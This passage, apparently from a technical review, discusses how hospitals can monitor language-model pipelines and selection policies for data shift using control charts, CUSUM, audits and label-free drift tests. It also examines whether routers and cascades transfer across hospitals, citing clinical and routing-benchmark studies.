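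Zhou and colleagues tested monitors on AI-drafted notes and clinicians' edits from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. The notes came from the 60 days before and after a known update to the AI scribe. Some monitors were fixed in advance, including one that measured distance from the average of 30 old notes, while others adapted as notes arrived.

An adaptive monitor estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to separate the notes before that point from those after it. It then scores the next note with this classifier and subtracts the average score of the 30 old notes. Call the difference r. The monitor updates a running total M by the rule

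M(new) = (1 + M(old)) × (1 + λr),

where λ is a small fixed number, and raises an alarm when M reaches a set level. If nothing has changed, r averages about zero and M grows by about one per note, so a level of 1,000 gives an average of at least 1,000 notes before a false alarm. If new notes consistently score 0.3 higher than old ones and λ is 0.5, M reaches 1,000 after only 35 notes.

At 1,000 notes a day, a hospital could get a false alarm every day, which may still be too many. Raising the level to 30,000 would reduce this to about one a month and, in the same example, delay detection only from 35 notes to 60. But the guarantee is exact only for a very large set of old notes. With only 30 old notes, their average score will be slightly off, and over tens of thousands of new notes this small error could build up into a false alarm. The method controlled false alarms well in the paper's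 tests, but a hospital that wants false alarms to be this rare would be wise to use more than 30 old notes.

The adaptive monitors detected the scribe's update much faster than the fixed ones. Choosing in advance what to monitor is hard. In a separate test on restaurant reviews, the true change was a rise in comments about ambience, and one fixed monitor that used text about ambience to detect that rise was still slow.

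One of the adaptive monitors used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the notes and edits. The hospital's staff found it more useful because it described what had changed, although it was not the fastest on the scribe data. After the update, clinicians made fewer edits to restructure drafts or remove redundant text, and many of the rheumatologists said the drafts had improved. An alarm would have correctly signaled a change, even though the change was an improvement. Shorter drafts could still disrupt a selection policy that uses note length.

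*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues against applying the usual idea of drift to general-purpose models. Any set of clinical notes is unfamiliar to such a model, so it makes little sense to ask whether the notes have drifted from its training data. The paper instead proposes monitoring capabilities, such as summarising, across all the tasks that depend on them. The objection is weaker for a selection policy, because its developers tuned the threshold on a specific set of notes that a hospital can use for comparison.

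### Watching the policy's decisions

The escalation rate is the policy's easiest output to monitor. A control chart plots it over time between two limits, usually three standard errors above and below the normal rate. If the normal rate is r and each point on the chart covers n notes, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). With a normal rate of 20% and 1,000 notes per point, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points and the limits are about 16.2% and 23.8%.

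The receiving hospital's escalation rate of 12% in the earlier 1,000-note example is far below the lower limit. But the policy could have failed just as badly without any change in the rate, for example if it still escalated 200 notes but caught only 40% of the small model's errors.

| | Source hospital | Receiving hospital, rate falls | Receiving hospital, rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes escalated | 200 | 120 | 200 |
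| Small-model errors caught | 70 of 100 | 64 of 160 | 64 of 160 |
| System error | 3.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Alarm on the control chart | No | Yes | No |
| Errors expected in 100 accepted notes | About 4 | About 11 | 12 |

The last column is the worst of the three, but the chart raises no alarm. Reviewing the escalated notes would not help much either, because the small model is wrong on 32% of them, close to the 35% at the source hospital.

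A chart like this is also poor at detecting gradual change. If the rate slipped to 18%, only about 7% of weekly readings would fall below the limit, so an alarm would take 14 weeks on average. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small shortfalls. For example, it could take each week's shortfall below 20%, subtract an allowance of 0.6 points, and add the result to a total that never goes below zero. With an alarm at 6.3 points, it would usually detect the same slip in five or six weeks. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, describes earlier work that used CUSUM charts to track the performance of medical AI.

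*TRIAGE*, a 2026 review, points out that overall figures can hide a problem in one group of patients. Charting each ward separately can help, but smaller samples need wider limits. For a ward with 100 notes per reading, the limits are 8% and 32%, so a fall to 12% would raise no alarm. These calculations also treat notes as independent, but notes about the same patient or by the same doctor resemble each other, which makes the rate vary more than the formula predicts. A hospital should therefore check the limits against several months of its own readings.

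The distribution of scores contains more information than the escalation rate. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of scores below each value in two sets of notes and finds the largest gap. With 1,000 old notes and 1,000 new ones, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The fall in the escalation rate from 20% to 12% is a gap of 8 points at the threshold, so this test would detect it too. It might also detect a change elsewhere in the distribution that left the escalation rate the same. But with 10,000 notes in each group, a gap of 2 points is enough to trigger an alarm, so a large hospital can get alarms about differences too small to matter.

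### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A hospital can also use the model's stated probabilities to estimate its accuracy. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the expected number of errors is

Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the accepted answers.

If the policy accepts 800 answers with an average probability of 0.9625, the estimate is 30 errors, which matches the true number at the source hospital. The estimate can adjust to new notes as long as the model becomes less confident when it becomes less accurate. If vaguer notes lowered the average probability to 0.90, the estimate would rise to 80 errors.

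Estimating errors from the model's average confidence fails when the model is confidently wrong. At the receiving hospital, the average could stay at 0.96, giving an estimate of 32 errors among 800 accepted answers, while the actual number rose to 96. An average over many questions can also be accurate while one question goes badly wrong, as bone invasion did in Mallick and Roy's study.

If a cascade uses the same probability to decide which answers to accept, its acceptance threshold limits how high the estimated error rate can go. For example, if it accepts only answers with a probability of at least 0.94, the average among accepted answers can't fall below 0.94. The estimated error rate therefore can't exceed 6%, even if the true rate is 12%, and an alert set to trigger above 6% would never trigger.

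### What a monitor can't see without labels

All of these monitors use only the notes and the pipeline's outputs, so they cannot detect a change in the correct answers that leaves both the same. Suppose clinicians copy "NED" forward as often as before but stop checking whether it is still true. The notes look no different, and the pipeline gives the same answers with the same confidence, but more of those answers are wrong. Better statistical methods would not help, because the data lack the information needed to detect the change.

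Monitoring without labels is more promising when the cause of a failure shows up in the text, as a new heading would. Even then, it detects only the change, and whether that change does harm can depend on the model. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020) used a classifier to measure the shift between two record systems in MIMIC-III, then estimated how much it harmed several models built on that data. With logistic regression, the shift did the most harm to predictions of death and little to predictions of length of stay. With a neural network, it harmed none of the yes-or-no predictions.

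Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, had some success detecting harmful shifts without labels. They studied a model that used structured data to predict deaths at seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitor applied the maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs, because this worked better than the alternatives in tests with artificial shifts. They tracked changes over time with a rolling 14-day window.

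The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and the model's ranking score for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower after those changes. It also detected a shift when a model trained at community hospitals moved to academic ones, but not when a model moved from academic hospitals to community ones. It did not detect a shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive heart test, perhaps because the switch had little effect on the model. It found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, although the rolling window flagged April 2020.

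In an earlier version of the study, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts for the responsible deployment* (2023), the monitor raised an alarm about patients aged 45 to 64, although the model still ranked them as well as before. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, a study of X-rays, also found that performance was a poor guide to whether the data had drifted, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images.

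Even with labels, a hospital can miss a problem if it calculates the wrong figure from them. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tracked older prediction models, which used notes and structured data, on past records from two German hospitals. At the community hospital, the sepsis model's ranking score fell only slightly, from 0.963 in 2018 to 0.956 in 2021, and sepsis was equally common in both years. But the share of patients with an alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2% at the same threshold. The delirium model's alert rate rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

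Counting alerts would have revealed this without any labels, whereas the ranking score needs labels and did not show it. Alert rates probably rose because patients' records contained more and more observations. At the other hospital, a specialist heart and diabetes centre, records also grew, but alert rates stayed level. An estimate of the models' clinical benefit did not change significantly at either hospital, so the rise was mainly a workload problem. The models predicted illness and did not select notes, but this case is still one of the better arguments for a control chart at each hospital.

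### Auditing accepted answers

A random audit is the most direct way to find out whether the policy is accepting wrong answers. For example, a clinician could check 100 accepted answers against the patients' records each month. In the version of the example where the escalation rate stays at 20%, the audit would find about 12 errors rather than the 4 or so the hospital expected.

The hospital also has to choose how many errors should trigger an alarm. If the threshold is 8 errors, an audit would raise a false alarm about 3.5% of the time if the policy still worked as well as it did at the source hospital. It would detect the failure in the example about 92% of the time. Smaller failures are much harder to detect. If the error rate among accepted answers rose from 3.75% to 6%, the same audit would miss the change three times out of four.

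Checking 100 answers by hand takes 25 to 33 hours at 15 to 20 minutes per record. A hospital could save much of that time by running the strong model on a random sample of accepted notes and having a person check only those where the two models disagree. At the earlier estimate of 2.2 cents per discharge summary, running GPT-6 Astra on 1,000 summaries would cost about $22. If the two models rarely made the same mistake, they would disagree on roughly 6% of accepted notes at the source hospital and 14% at the receiving one.

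This cheaper audit misses any error that both models make, and two models reading the same outdated "NED" may well agree. An automatic check is more convincing when it uses information that the first system didn't have. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes language models that check a commercial tool for detecting bleeding in the brain. They read radiologists' reports, which contain a human judgement of the scan that the tool doesn't have. A cancer pipeline could similarly compare its answers with later pathology reports, but only for patients who had a biopsy.

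An audit of accepted answers also can't find notes that the filter dropped. In the keyword example, the filter drops 865 notes at the receiving hospital, 20 of which are relevant. A random sample of 100 dropped notes would contain about two relevant ones, compared with fewer than one at the source hospital, so the difference would be very hard to see. It would be more efficient to have a language model read a much larger sample of the dropped notes and pass any apparent mention of metastases to a person.

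The questions reviewers ask matter as much as the sample size. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers a tool that advised clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found that the advice on managing patients matched local guidelines in 99% of them, but that 115 (7.8%) contained actively harmful recommendations. A review that checked only for agreement with the guidelines would have missed at least 101 of those 115. Clinicians did not reliably catch the errors either, since 67 of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes.

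### Relying on users

Hospitals might not be able to rely on users to report bad answers. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an assistant at a university hospital in Brussels that answers clinicians' questions about patients. During a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of its 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then made it available to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it but submitted only 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of its answers.

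The pilot's volunteers were probably more enthusiastic than most users, so some decline was likely. But clinicians in a hurry have little reason to rate an answer that seems good enough, and they can't report an error they haven't noticed. The ratings were also unreliable. One user gave a thumbs-up to an answer while commenting that it had misdescribed an eye operation.

The few comments were still useful for finding problems with selection. The assistant reads up to 20 of the hospital's own documents per question, within a limit of 50,000 characters, so it can miss facts that are in the record. Omission was the most common reason for a negative rating. One user noticed that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology reports, and the team traced a missing pathology result to faulty indexing. A control chart of confidence scores might never have revealed the indexing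 fault. Griot and colleagues suggest adding random samples of conversations and automatic checks by a second model, because ratings alone are too sparse.

Staff can also report changes in the notes themselves. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* (2021) recommends a process for frontline staff to flag possible shifts to the committee that oversees the hospital's AI. The person who rewrites a template knows about the change before any statistical test could detect it. Requiring anyone who changes a template to tell the team that runs the pipeline would take very little effort.

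### How many hospitals monitor

In a 2024 survey, 79% of American hospitals that use predictive AI said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% said they had done so for all or most of them. Another 18% said they didn't know (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*).

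These numbers probably overstate how common monitoring is. A hospital that had checked a model once could truthfully answer yes, and the published results do not separate one-time checks from continuous monitoring. About half of the hospitals did not respond, although Chang and colleagues weighted the results to compensate. The survey also covered models that predict or classify, such as those for readmission risk, not language-model pipelines. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report testing accuracy locally, so the hospitals with the least capacity to tune a policy may also be the least likely to notice when it fails.

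### After an alarm

A hospital has to limit false alarms if it expects staff to act on real ones. A chart with limits at three standard errors gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings. At that rate, a hospital with 50 charts, each read daily, would have about 49 false alarms a year. If the policy failed twice a year, only about one alarm in 25 would be real, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The study of German hospitals describes the same problem with alerts to clinicians, who become desensitised when too many are unnecessary.

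Widening the limits to four standard errors would cut false alarms across the 50 charts to about one a year. The lower limit on the 1,000-note chart would be 14.9%, so the fall to 12% would still raise an alarm. But small changes would take longer to detect. A hospital can also respond to most alarms in the notes or scores with a small audit, and take more disruptive steps only if the audit finds extra errors.

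To find out what changed, the hospital can then run a fixed set of old notes through the current pipeline. If the answers differ from the earlier ones by more than the usual variation between runs, the software has changed, perhaps because a supplier replaced the model. Otherwise, the notes are the more likely cause.

*Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes* (Vaez-Ghaemi, Jia and Agrawal, 2026) presents SIReNs, a method that picks representative notes from two sets, such as old and new ones, so that a reader can see how the sets differ. On a benchmark that creates known shifts in collections of real notes, SIReNs recovered obvious shifts in yes-or-no features well but struggled with subtle ones. For features that vary by degree, it fell well short of a method that was given the true answer. It would probably be better at revealing a newly printed heading than a slow increase in note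 length. The benchmark tests explanations of a shift and does not measure whether the shift harms a model or a selection policy.

*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (2024) argues that hospitals need to prepare for such changes as well as react to them. Preparing means deciding in advance how to respond to an alarm and who has the authority to do it. There are four main responses.

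The hospital can send all unfamiliar notes to the strong model while someone investigates. This contains the problem at a modest cost, provided that the strong model can handle those notes. For example, if a new template appears on 100 of every 1,000 notes and the policy already escalates 20 of them, escalating the other 80 raises the overall escalation rate from 20% to 28%. This works best when a simple feature, such as the template's name, identifies the notes. Otherwise, the hospital must tune another threshold to decide which notes count as unfamiliar.

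A hospital can return to a safe default by sending every note to the strong model. In the 1,000-note example, this would remove most of the errors if the strong model stayed as accurate on the new notes, but it would need at least five times as many calls. A hospital that escalates notes to people instead would rarely have enough reviewers to read them all. A hospital could also restore the last version of the pipeline that passed a test, but this helps only if the software caused the failure. If a new template caused it, the old threshold has no special advantage.

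If the hospital pauses the pipeline, a cancer registry can usually wait a week for its data. Pausing a sepsis warning system is riskier because clinicians may have come to depend on it, so the hospital first needs another way to watch those patients. The hospital may also need to correct answers the pipeline produced before the pause, which is easier if it has recorded which version produced each one.

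**Re-tuning the policy** requires labelled notes, and the hospital should test the new threshold before using it. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends reassessing performance claims whenever a threshold changes. Subasri and colleagues found that updating their model after a drift alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. However, their reported gain of 0.44 in ranking score over an unchanged model is hard to believe. The maximum score is 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, which is close to chance.

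A hospital can easily overestimate how much a new threshold helped. If an audit finds 9 errors in 100 notes when the true rate is still 3.75%, the next audit will probably find about 4, even if the hospital changes nothing. A hospital that changed its threshold between the audits could mistake this chance drop for an improvement. To avoid this, it can apply both the old and the new threshold to the same fresh sample of labelled notes and compare the errors each accepts.

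## Whether selection policies transfer worse than the models they choose between

Comparing an old threshold with a new one on the same notes shows which is better at that hospital, but not whether the policy needed its own test. The four views disagree about that question more than any other. If a policy does well wherever its models do, a hospital can validate the models in the ordinary way and leave the policy alone. But if policies often fail where the models still do well, a hospital can't take good results for the models as evidence that the policy works.

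### Measuring a policy against a fixed model

A policy can lose accuracy at a new hospital just because its models do. To separate the two, a hospital can compare the policy with a fixed model, meaning one of the same models used alone on every note. The policy's gain is its accuracy minus the fixed model's. It follows that

change in the policy's accuracy = change in the fixed model's accuracy + change in the gain.

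If the gain shrinks at the receiving hospital, the policy has transferred worse than the fixed model. This sum doesn't depend on the order of the steps, as the earlier split of errors between model and policy did. But it does depend on which model is the fixed one. The 1,000-note example gives two very different answers:

| | Source hospital | Receiving hospital | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
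| Accuracy of the cascade | 96.6% | 90.2% | −6.4 |
| Accuracy of the small model alone | 90.0% | 84.0% | −6.0 |
| Accuracy of the strong model alone | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0 |
| Gain over the small model | +6.6 | +6.2 | −0.4 |
| Gain over the strong model | −1.4 | −7.8 | −6.4 |

The policy transferred almost perfectly when compared with the small model, but it accounts for the whole loss when compared with the strong one. Both calculations are correct, so saying that a policy "transfers well" means little without specifying the fixed model used for comparison. The most useful comparison is with the model the hospital would have used without a policy. This is normally the model that performed best at the source hospital among those the receiving hospital can afford and is allowed to run.

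Some studies also take cost into account, by subtracting a penalty for it from the accuracy of both the policy and the fixed model.

### The clinical evidence

In the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, Owens and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest improvements from a clinical selection policy. Their triage rule used uncertainty to choose 10% of patients for a language model to check for arterial disease, and sensitivity (the share of true cases found) rose from 0.18 to 0.97.

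That is a gain over a very weak starting point, so we can infer little from it about the gain over the obvious alternative of using the language model for everyone. A test on outside patients would count as external validation of the policy only if the team had fixed the cut-off beforehand.

The figures also suggest how the policy could fail elsewhere. Suppose both sensitivities cover the whole group of patients, and the first system's answer stood for everyone the rule didn't send to the language model. The rule must then have sent at least 79% of the patients with the disease to the language model (0.97 − 0.18). Since it sent only 10% of all patients, at most 12.7% of all patients can have had the disease (0.10 / 0.79). At a hospital where 20% of patients had it, a rule that still sent 10% could send at most half of those with the disease. If the first system again found 18% of cases, sensitivity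 could not exceed 0.68, however good the language model was. A frozen cut-off might send more than 10% and avoid this limit, but it would cost more.

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy that chooses what information a model receives for each patient. The system, Cedar, uses a language model to predict the health of children with diabetes at Texas Children's Hospital two years after diagnosis. Its inputs are laboratory values, drugs and facts drawn from social workers' notes. The policy decides whether to add a risk score from a conventional trained model, based on how much Cedar's answers vary across repeated runs and on the trained model's confidence.

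For good control of blood sugar in children with type 1 diabetes, Cedar's ranking score rose as the policy showed the extra score for more patients, and the gain reached 0.028 when it did so for all of them. For abnormal blood fats in the same children, showing the extra score more often made Cedar slightly worse, with the difference going from −0.004 to −0.023. The best rule was therefore close to always showing the extra score for blood sugar control and never showing it for blood fats, and choosing patient by patient added little.

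The same team ran Cedar on intensive care records from Boston in MIMIC-IV, but they describe no routing in that test. They gave Cedar new background facts for the new tasks and retrained the conventional models on Boston patients. Cedar had the best ranking score for death within a year (0.852, against 0.830 for the best trained model), but it trailed by 0.073 for death in hospital and by 0.041 for readmission. In Houston it had led on all seven outcomes for type 2 diabetes. A policy that had learned in Houston to select Cedar would therefore have picked the weaker model for two of the three Boston tasks. The tasks and patients also differed, so the change of hospital may have had little to do with Cedar's weaker results.

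A result from within the Houston hospital is more telling. Palacios and colleagues tried withholding Cedar's least certain predictions, as a cascade does when it escalates. In type 2 diabetes, when they used the variation between Cedar's repeated answers to choose which 20% to withhold, the ranking score for the remaining patients rose from 0.767 to 0.803. In type 1 diabetes, withholding by the same signal made the score worse. The signal did not carry over between the two groups, even though Cedar beat the trained models on average in both. A simpler signal, the distance of Cedar's probability from 0.5, worked in both groups.

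In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) froze an uncertainty cut-off but didn't test it at a second institution. All their reports came from the University of California, San Diego. A language model read reports of heart CT scans and recorded how narrow each coronary artery was. The team measured the model's uncertainty by the gap in probability between its top two choices at the least certain point in the answer. They set the cut-off at the median gap among 1,077 arteries that radiologists had also labelled from the reports, so about half of the answers counted as uncertain.

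That half contained 69 of the 110 errors. A hospital that used the cut-off to choose answers for review would check half of them and find 63% of the errors, compared with about 50% if it chose half at random. So the policy was weak even on the notes used to set its cut-off. The gap was more useful when combined with disease severity, the amount of calcium and the artery involved.

The team then applied the same cut-off to 1,641 arteries of patients who later had an invasive test, which is more reliable than a CT scan. About 46% of the answers counted as uncertain, so the workload would have changed only slightly. But the cut-off did not help predict whether the two tests agreed about a serious blockage, since it marked 44% of the disagreements and 46% of the agreements as uncertain.

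Both the patients and the definition of an error changed, so this isn't a clean test of transfer. In 42 of the disagreements, radiologists had also labelled the CT report. The language model had read 38 of those reports correctly, so those 38 errors came from the scan or its interpretation. A policy based on the model's uncertainty can't catch a mistake that is already in the report, just as it couldn't catch the outdated "NED" in Note B.

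These studies, along with L2D-Clinical and the epilepsy pipeline, don't settle whether selection policies transfer worse than the models they choose between, because none of them compared a frozen policy with a fixed model at a second hospital. L2D-Clinical has results only from Boston notes, and the Michigan team had to rewrite the epilepsy pipeline's selection rule.

### Routers on unfamiliar questions

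Research outside medicine comes closer to answering this question. Routing benchmarks record how every model answered every question, so researchers can change what a router has learned while keeping the models' answers fixed, and attribute any loss in performance to the router alone. These routers choose a model based on the text of a question, and none of the studies tested them on clinical notes.

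*LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) compares six routers that choose among nine models. The team's own router, SharedTrunkNet, passes the question through a separate language model and uses that model's internal activity to predict which of the nine will answer correctly. To test a mild shift, the team trained each router on science and mathematics questions from an exam-style benchmark and tested it on humanities and social science questions from the same benchmark. To test a hard shift, they removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of research-level questions, from the training data and tested on it. The table gives the accuracy of four of the routers when trained on the full mixture and when trained on the restricted data.

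| Router | Mild shift | Loss (points) | Hard shift | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedTrunkNet | 88.90% → 88.15% | 0.74 | 44.33% → 32.90% | 11.43 |
| GraphRouter | 91.29% → 85.61% | 5.68 | 49.96% → 32.90% | 17.06 |
| Vote of similar questions | 85.78% → 85.36% | 0.43 | 29.80% → 23.43% | 6.37 |
| Separate predictor per model | 86.93% → 86.53% | 0.40 | 39.02% → 12.82% | 26.20 |

Two of the other routers lost less under the mild shift than SharedTrunkNet, whose loss of 0.74 points Varshney and colleagues describe as the smallest. One of those two, the separate predictor per model, lost the most under the hard shift, so a good result on slightly unfamiliar questions was a poor guide to results on very unfamiliar ones. GraphRouter was the most accurate on both sets with full training but only fourth of the six after the mild shift, so choosing a router by its results on familiar questions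 could also mislead.

These losses show that a policy can get much worse even when its models don't change. But they are differences between a router and a better-trained version of the same router, so they don't show whether a single model would have done better than the router on the unfamiliar questions.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, using two benchmarks, RouterBench with 11 models and SPROUT with 13. Each benchmark contains several families of questions, such as school mathematics problems. They removed one family at a time from the training data and tested the routers on it. They scored each choice as accuracy minus λ times cost, and averaged the results over 13 values of λ, from zero, which ignores cost, to one that penalises it heavily.

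The simplest router in the study finds the 100 training questions closest in meaning to the new one, averages each model's performance and cost on them, and picks the model with the best balance of the two.

| System | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed model on the training families | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| 100 questions closest in meaning | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| 100 questions closest in a language model's internal activity | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
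| SharedTrunkNet, adapted to this score | 0.6949 | 0.7829 |

The router that searches by meaning did no better than using one model for everything, but the other two routers in the table beat the fixed model. When λ was zero, so that only accuracy counted, no router in the study beat it. On unfamiliar questions, the better routers could therefore still save money at a given level of accuracy, but none was more accurate than the best fixed model. To be more accurate, a router has to identify questions that the best model gets wrong and a weaker one gets right, which is much harder than identifying easy questions.

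Torti and colleagues also examined why the search by meaning failed. On RouterBench, when a question's own family was in the training data, 95.5% of its nearest neighbours came from that family. With the family removed, one other family supplied 78% of the neighbours on average. These neighbours resembled the question in topic or format, but results on them poorly predicted which model would do well. Searching by a language model's internal activity found neighbours with the same answer format (multiple choice or free text) 99.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the search by meaning. Format was only part of the explanation, because restricting the search by meaning to questions with the same format recovered most of the improvement on RouterBench, with a score of 0.6974, but much less of it on SPROUT.

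*SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) also bears on how much routers depend on recognising the kind of question. Its router starts with 16 questions about a request, such as how many steps of reasoning it needs and how ambiguous it is. A second model then uses the probabilities of the answers to predict how well each of 20 language models will do. With each of 15 datasets split into training and test questions, the router averaged 72.1% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the best single model.

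But a router given only the category of a question's dataset (mathematics, code, logic, knowledge or emotions) reached 71.1%, which was more than two thirds of the improvement. Since every dataset appeared in the training data, a router could do well on the test by recognizing these categories. A question from an unfamiliar domain would have no such label, so a router that relied on it would have little basis for choosing a model. The 16 questions might transfer better, because "how much information must the model combine?" makes sense in any domain, but the router still has to learn from past results which model suits each answer.

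### Choosing a fair fixed model

Whether a router beats a fixed model can depend on whether the fixed model is chosen before or after seeing results from the receiving hospital. Suppose model A is 90% accurate at the source hospital and 84% at the receiving one, while model B is 88% accurate at the source and 89% at the receiving hospital. A frozen router scores 87% at the receiving hospital. That is 3 percentage points better than A, the model the source results favour, but 2 points worse than B. Knowing to choose B would have required labels from the receiving hospital, which the router didn't have either.

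*False Floors* measures the effect of mistakenly using the test labels to choose the best fixed model, with a harm score in which lower is better. This made the model look better by 0.003 to 0.030 when the researchers split the questions at random, and by 0.045 to 0.113 when they held out whole categories. The second range is much higher because a random split puts the same kinds of question in training and test, so the model that does best in training usually does about as well as any in the test. When the test category is new, a different model is more likely to be best.

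The error is therefore largest in tests meant to measure transfer. Picking the fixed model with the test labels can make routers appear to fail on unfamiliar data even when they have beaten every model that could have been picked in advance.

By this standard, Torti and colleagues' result is sound. They chose the fixed model using only the training families, so an unfair comparison doesn't explain why the routers failed to improve on its accuracy. Perifanis and colleagues chose theirs by its average accuracy on the evaluation data, which favours the fixed model, but the router still outperformed it.

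The diabetes study may contain an example of the same problem. For each outcome, its main comparison sets Cedar against the trained model with the highest ranking score on the test patients. In type 1 diabetes, a trained model did slightly better than Cedar on blood sugar control and high blood pressure. Palacios and colleagues also tested a policy that used results on the training patients to pick either Cedar or a trained model for each outcome. The policy chose trained models for the same two outcomes, but its overall ranking score was 0.734, below the 0.759 of Cedar alone, even without a change of hospital. One possible reason is that the trained models that looked best in training were not the ones that did best on the test patients.

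### What carries over to notes

The results from general benchmarks make it more plausible that a selection policy can fail at a new hospital while its models still perform well. They can't show how often this happens, because the benchmarks test a different kind of shift. A router that moves from school mathematics to law has a new task, and models differ a lot in which tasks they are good at. In a registry pipeline, the question about metastases is the same at every hospital, and only the notes change. The best model at one hospital may well remain the best at the next, as it did in the earlier study of diagnosis codes, though the results on the Pakistani cancer notes are a reason not to assume this. The benchmarks therefore probably overstate the risk that a router will fail at a new hospital.

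These studies may understate the problem in other ways. Benchmark questions are short and contain everything the model needs. In a hospital, one of the more likely ways for a policy to fail is that a filter drops the relevant passage before any model reads it, and none of these studies included such a filter.

The finding that no router beat the best fixed model on accuracy also doesn't apply directly to cascades. A cascade can use the small model's answer and stated probability, which are more informative than the text alone as long as the probability means the same thing at the new hospital.

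The explanation for the routers' failure may generalize better than the numbers. A router that looks for similar notes could easily match them by template, much as a model can learn features of the hospital instead of the patient. At a hospital with other templates, the router would still find a nearest match, but that match might be useless for predicting how difficult the new note is.

### The missing study

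To settle this question, a study would need to run every model on every sampled note from several hospitals. Six hospitals would be a reasonable start if they included community hospitals, more than one record system, and at least two hospitals that share a system but use different templates. Each hospital would draw 2,000 notes at random before any filtering, then use 500 for tuning and 1,500 for testing.

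The researchers would run each candidate model on all the notes and store its answer, stated probability and cost. They could then replay any policy on the stored results without calling the models again. Each model should run once on the text that the filter keeps and once on the whole record, or as much of it as fits. Otherwise, an error caused by the filter dropping a sentence would look like the model's error. The epilepsy study could not distinguish between the two.

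With one hospital as the source, the study would compare five systems at each of the others:

| System | Notes from the receiving hospital used to set it up |
|---|---|
| Fixed model chosen at the source hospital | None |
| Frozen policy | None |
| Fixed model chosen at the receiving hospital | The 500 tuning notes |
| Policy with only its threshold reset | The 500 tuning notes |
| Policy refitted from the start | The 500 tuning notes |

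The main comparison is between the frozen policy and the fixed model chosen at the source hospital, since neither was adjusted using data from the receiving hospital. The study should also compare a re-tuned policy with the fixed model chosen using the same 500 notes. Otherwise, some of the policy's advantage could come from the local labels rather than from selection. The study should report accuracy and cost separately, because a policy may still reduce cost after transfer but lose accuracy. It should then combine the two measures using several different penalties per error.

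Random escalation at the same rate would be a useful control. In the 1,000-note example, escalating 120 notes at random at the receiving hospital would leave an error rate of about 14.3%, compared with 9.8% for the failing policy. The policy would still select notes better than chance, which a comparison with the strong model alone would not show.

The number of notes follows from how often the policy and the fixed model differ. If exactly one of them is right on a share d of the notes, the 95% margin of error for the gain at one hospital, with n test notes, is roughly

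1.96 × √(d / n).

With d at 8% and 1,500 notes, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for the gain at one hospital and about 2 points for the change in the gain between two hospitals. A test of this size could detect a fall of 6.4 points, like the one in the example, but not a fall of 1 point. Narrowing the margin for the change to 1 point would take about 6,100 test notes per hospital.

Annotators need to label only the notes on which the models disagree, as in the less laborious audit of accepted answers, because a note on which all the models agree can't affect the gain. In the example, the small and strong models would disagree about a yes-or-no question on at most 18% of the receiving hospital's notes, or 360 of 2,000. At 15 to 20 minutes each, labelling these would take 90 to 120 hours, compared with 500 to 667 hours for all 2,000. The hospitals would still want labels for a small random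 sample of the other notes, to find errors that all the models share.

Two precautions come from the existing studies. Torti and colleagues point out that a model's answers vary from run to run, so a weak model's win over a strong one on a given question may reflect chance. Running each model several times on a few hundred notes would show how many of these wins are real. In the diabetes team's Boston test, some outputs were cut off, which left one comparison model with a ranking score of 0.5. The team caught this in a pilot. In a study of transfer, longer notes at one hospital could also cut off outputs, and the result would look like a failure to transfer.

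Each hospital should then take a turn as the source. Six hospitals give 30 source-receiver pairs, but the results aren't independent, because the same notes appear in many of the pairs. The researchers should report the gain for every pair as well as the average. The two re-tuned policies would show whether a lost gain was due to the threshold or the ranking. If neither restores the gain at a hospital and the fixed model is affordable, that hospital has no reason to keep the policy.

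As with blended thresholds, the hospitals wouldn't have to share notes, only a table of scores, costs and whether each answer was right. Hospitals that can't use outside services could take part with open-weight models only, and their best fixed model would have to be one of those.
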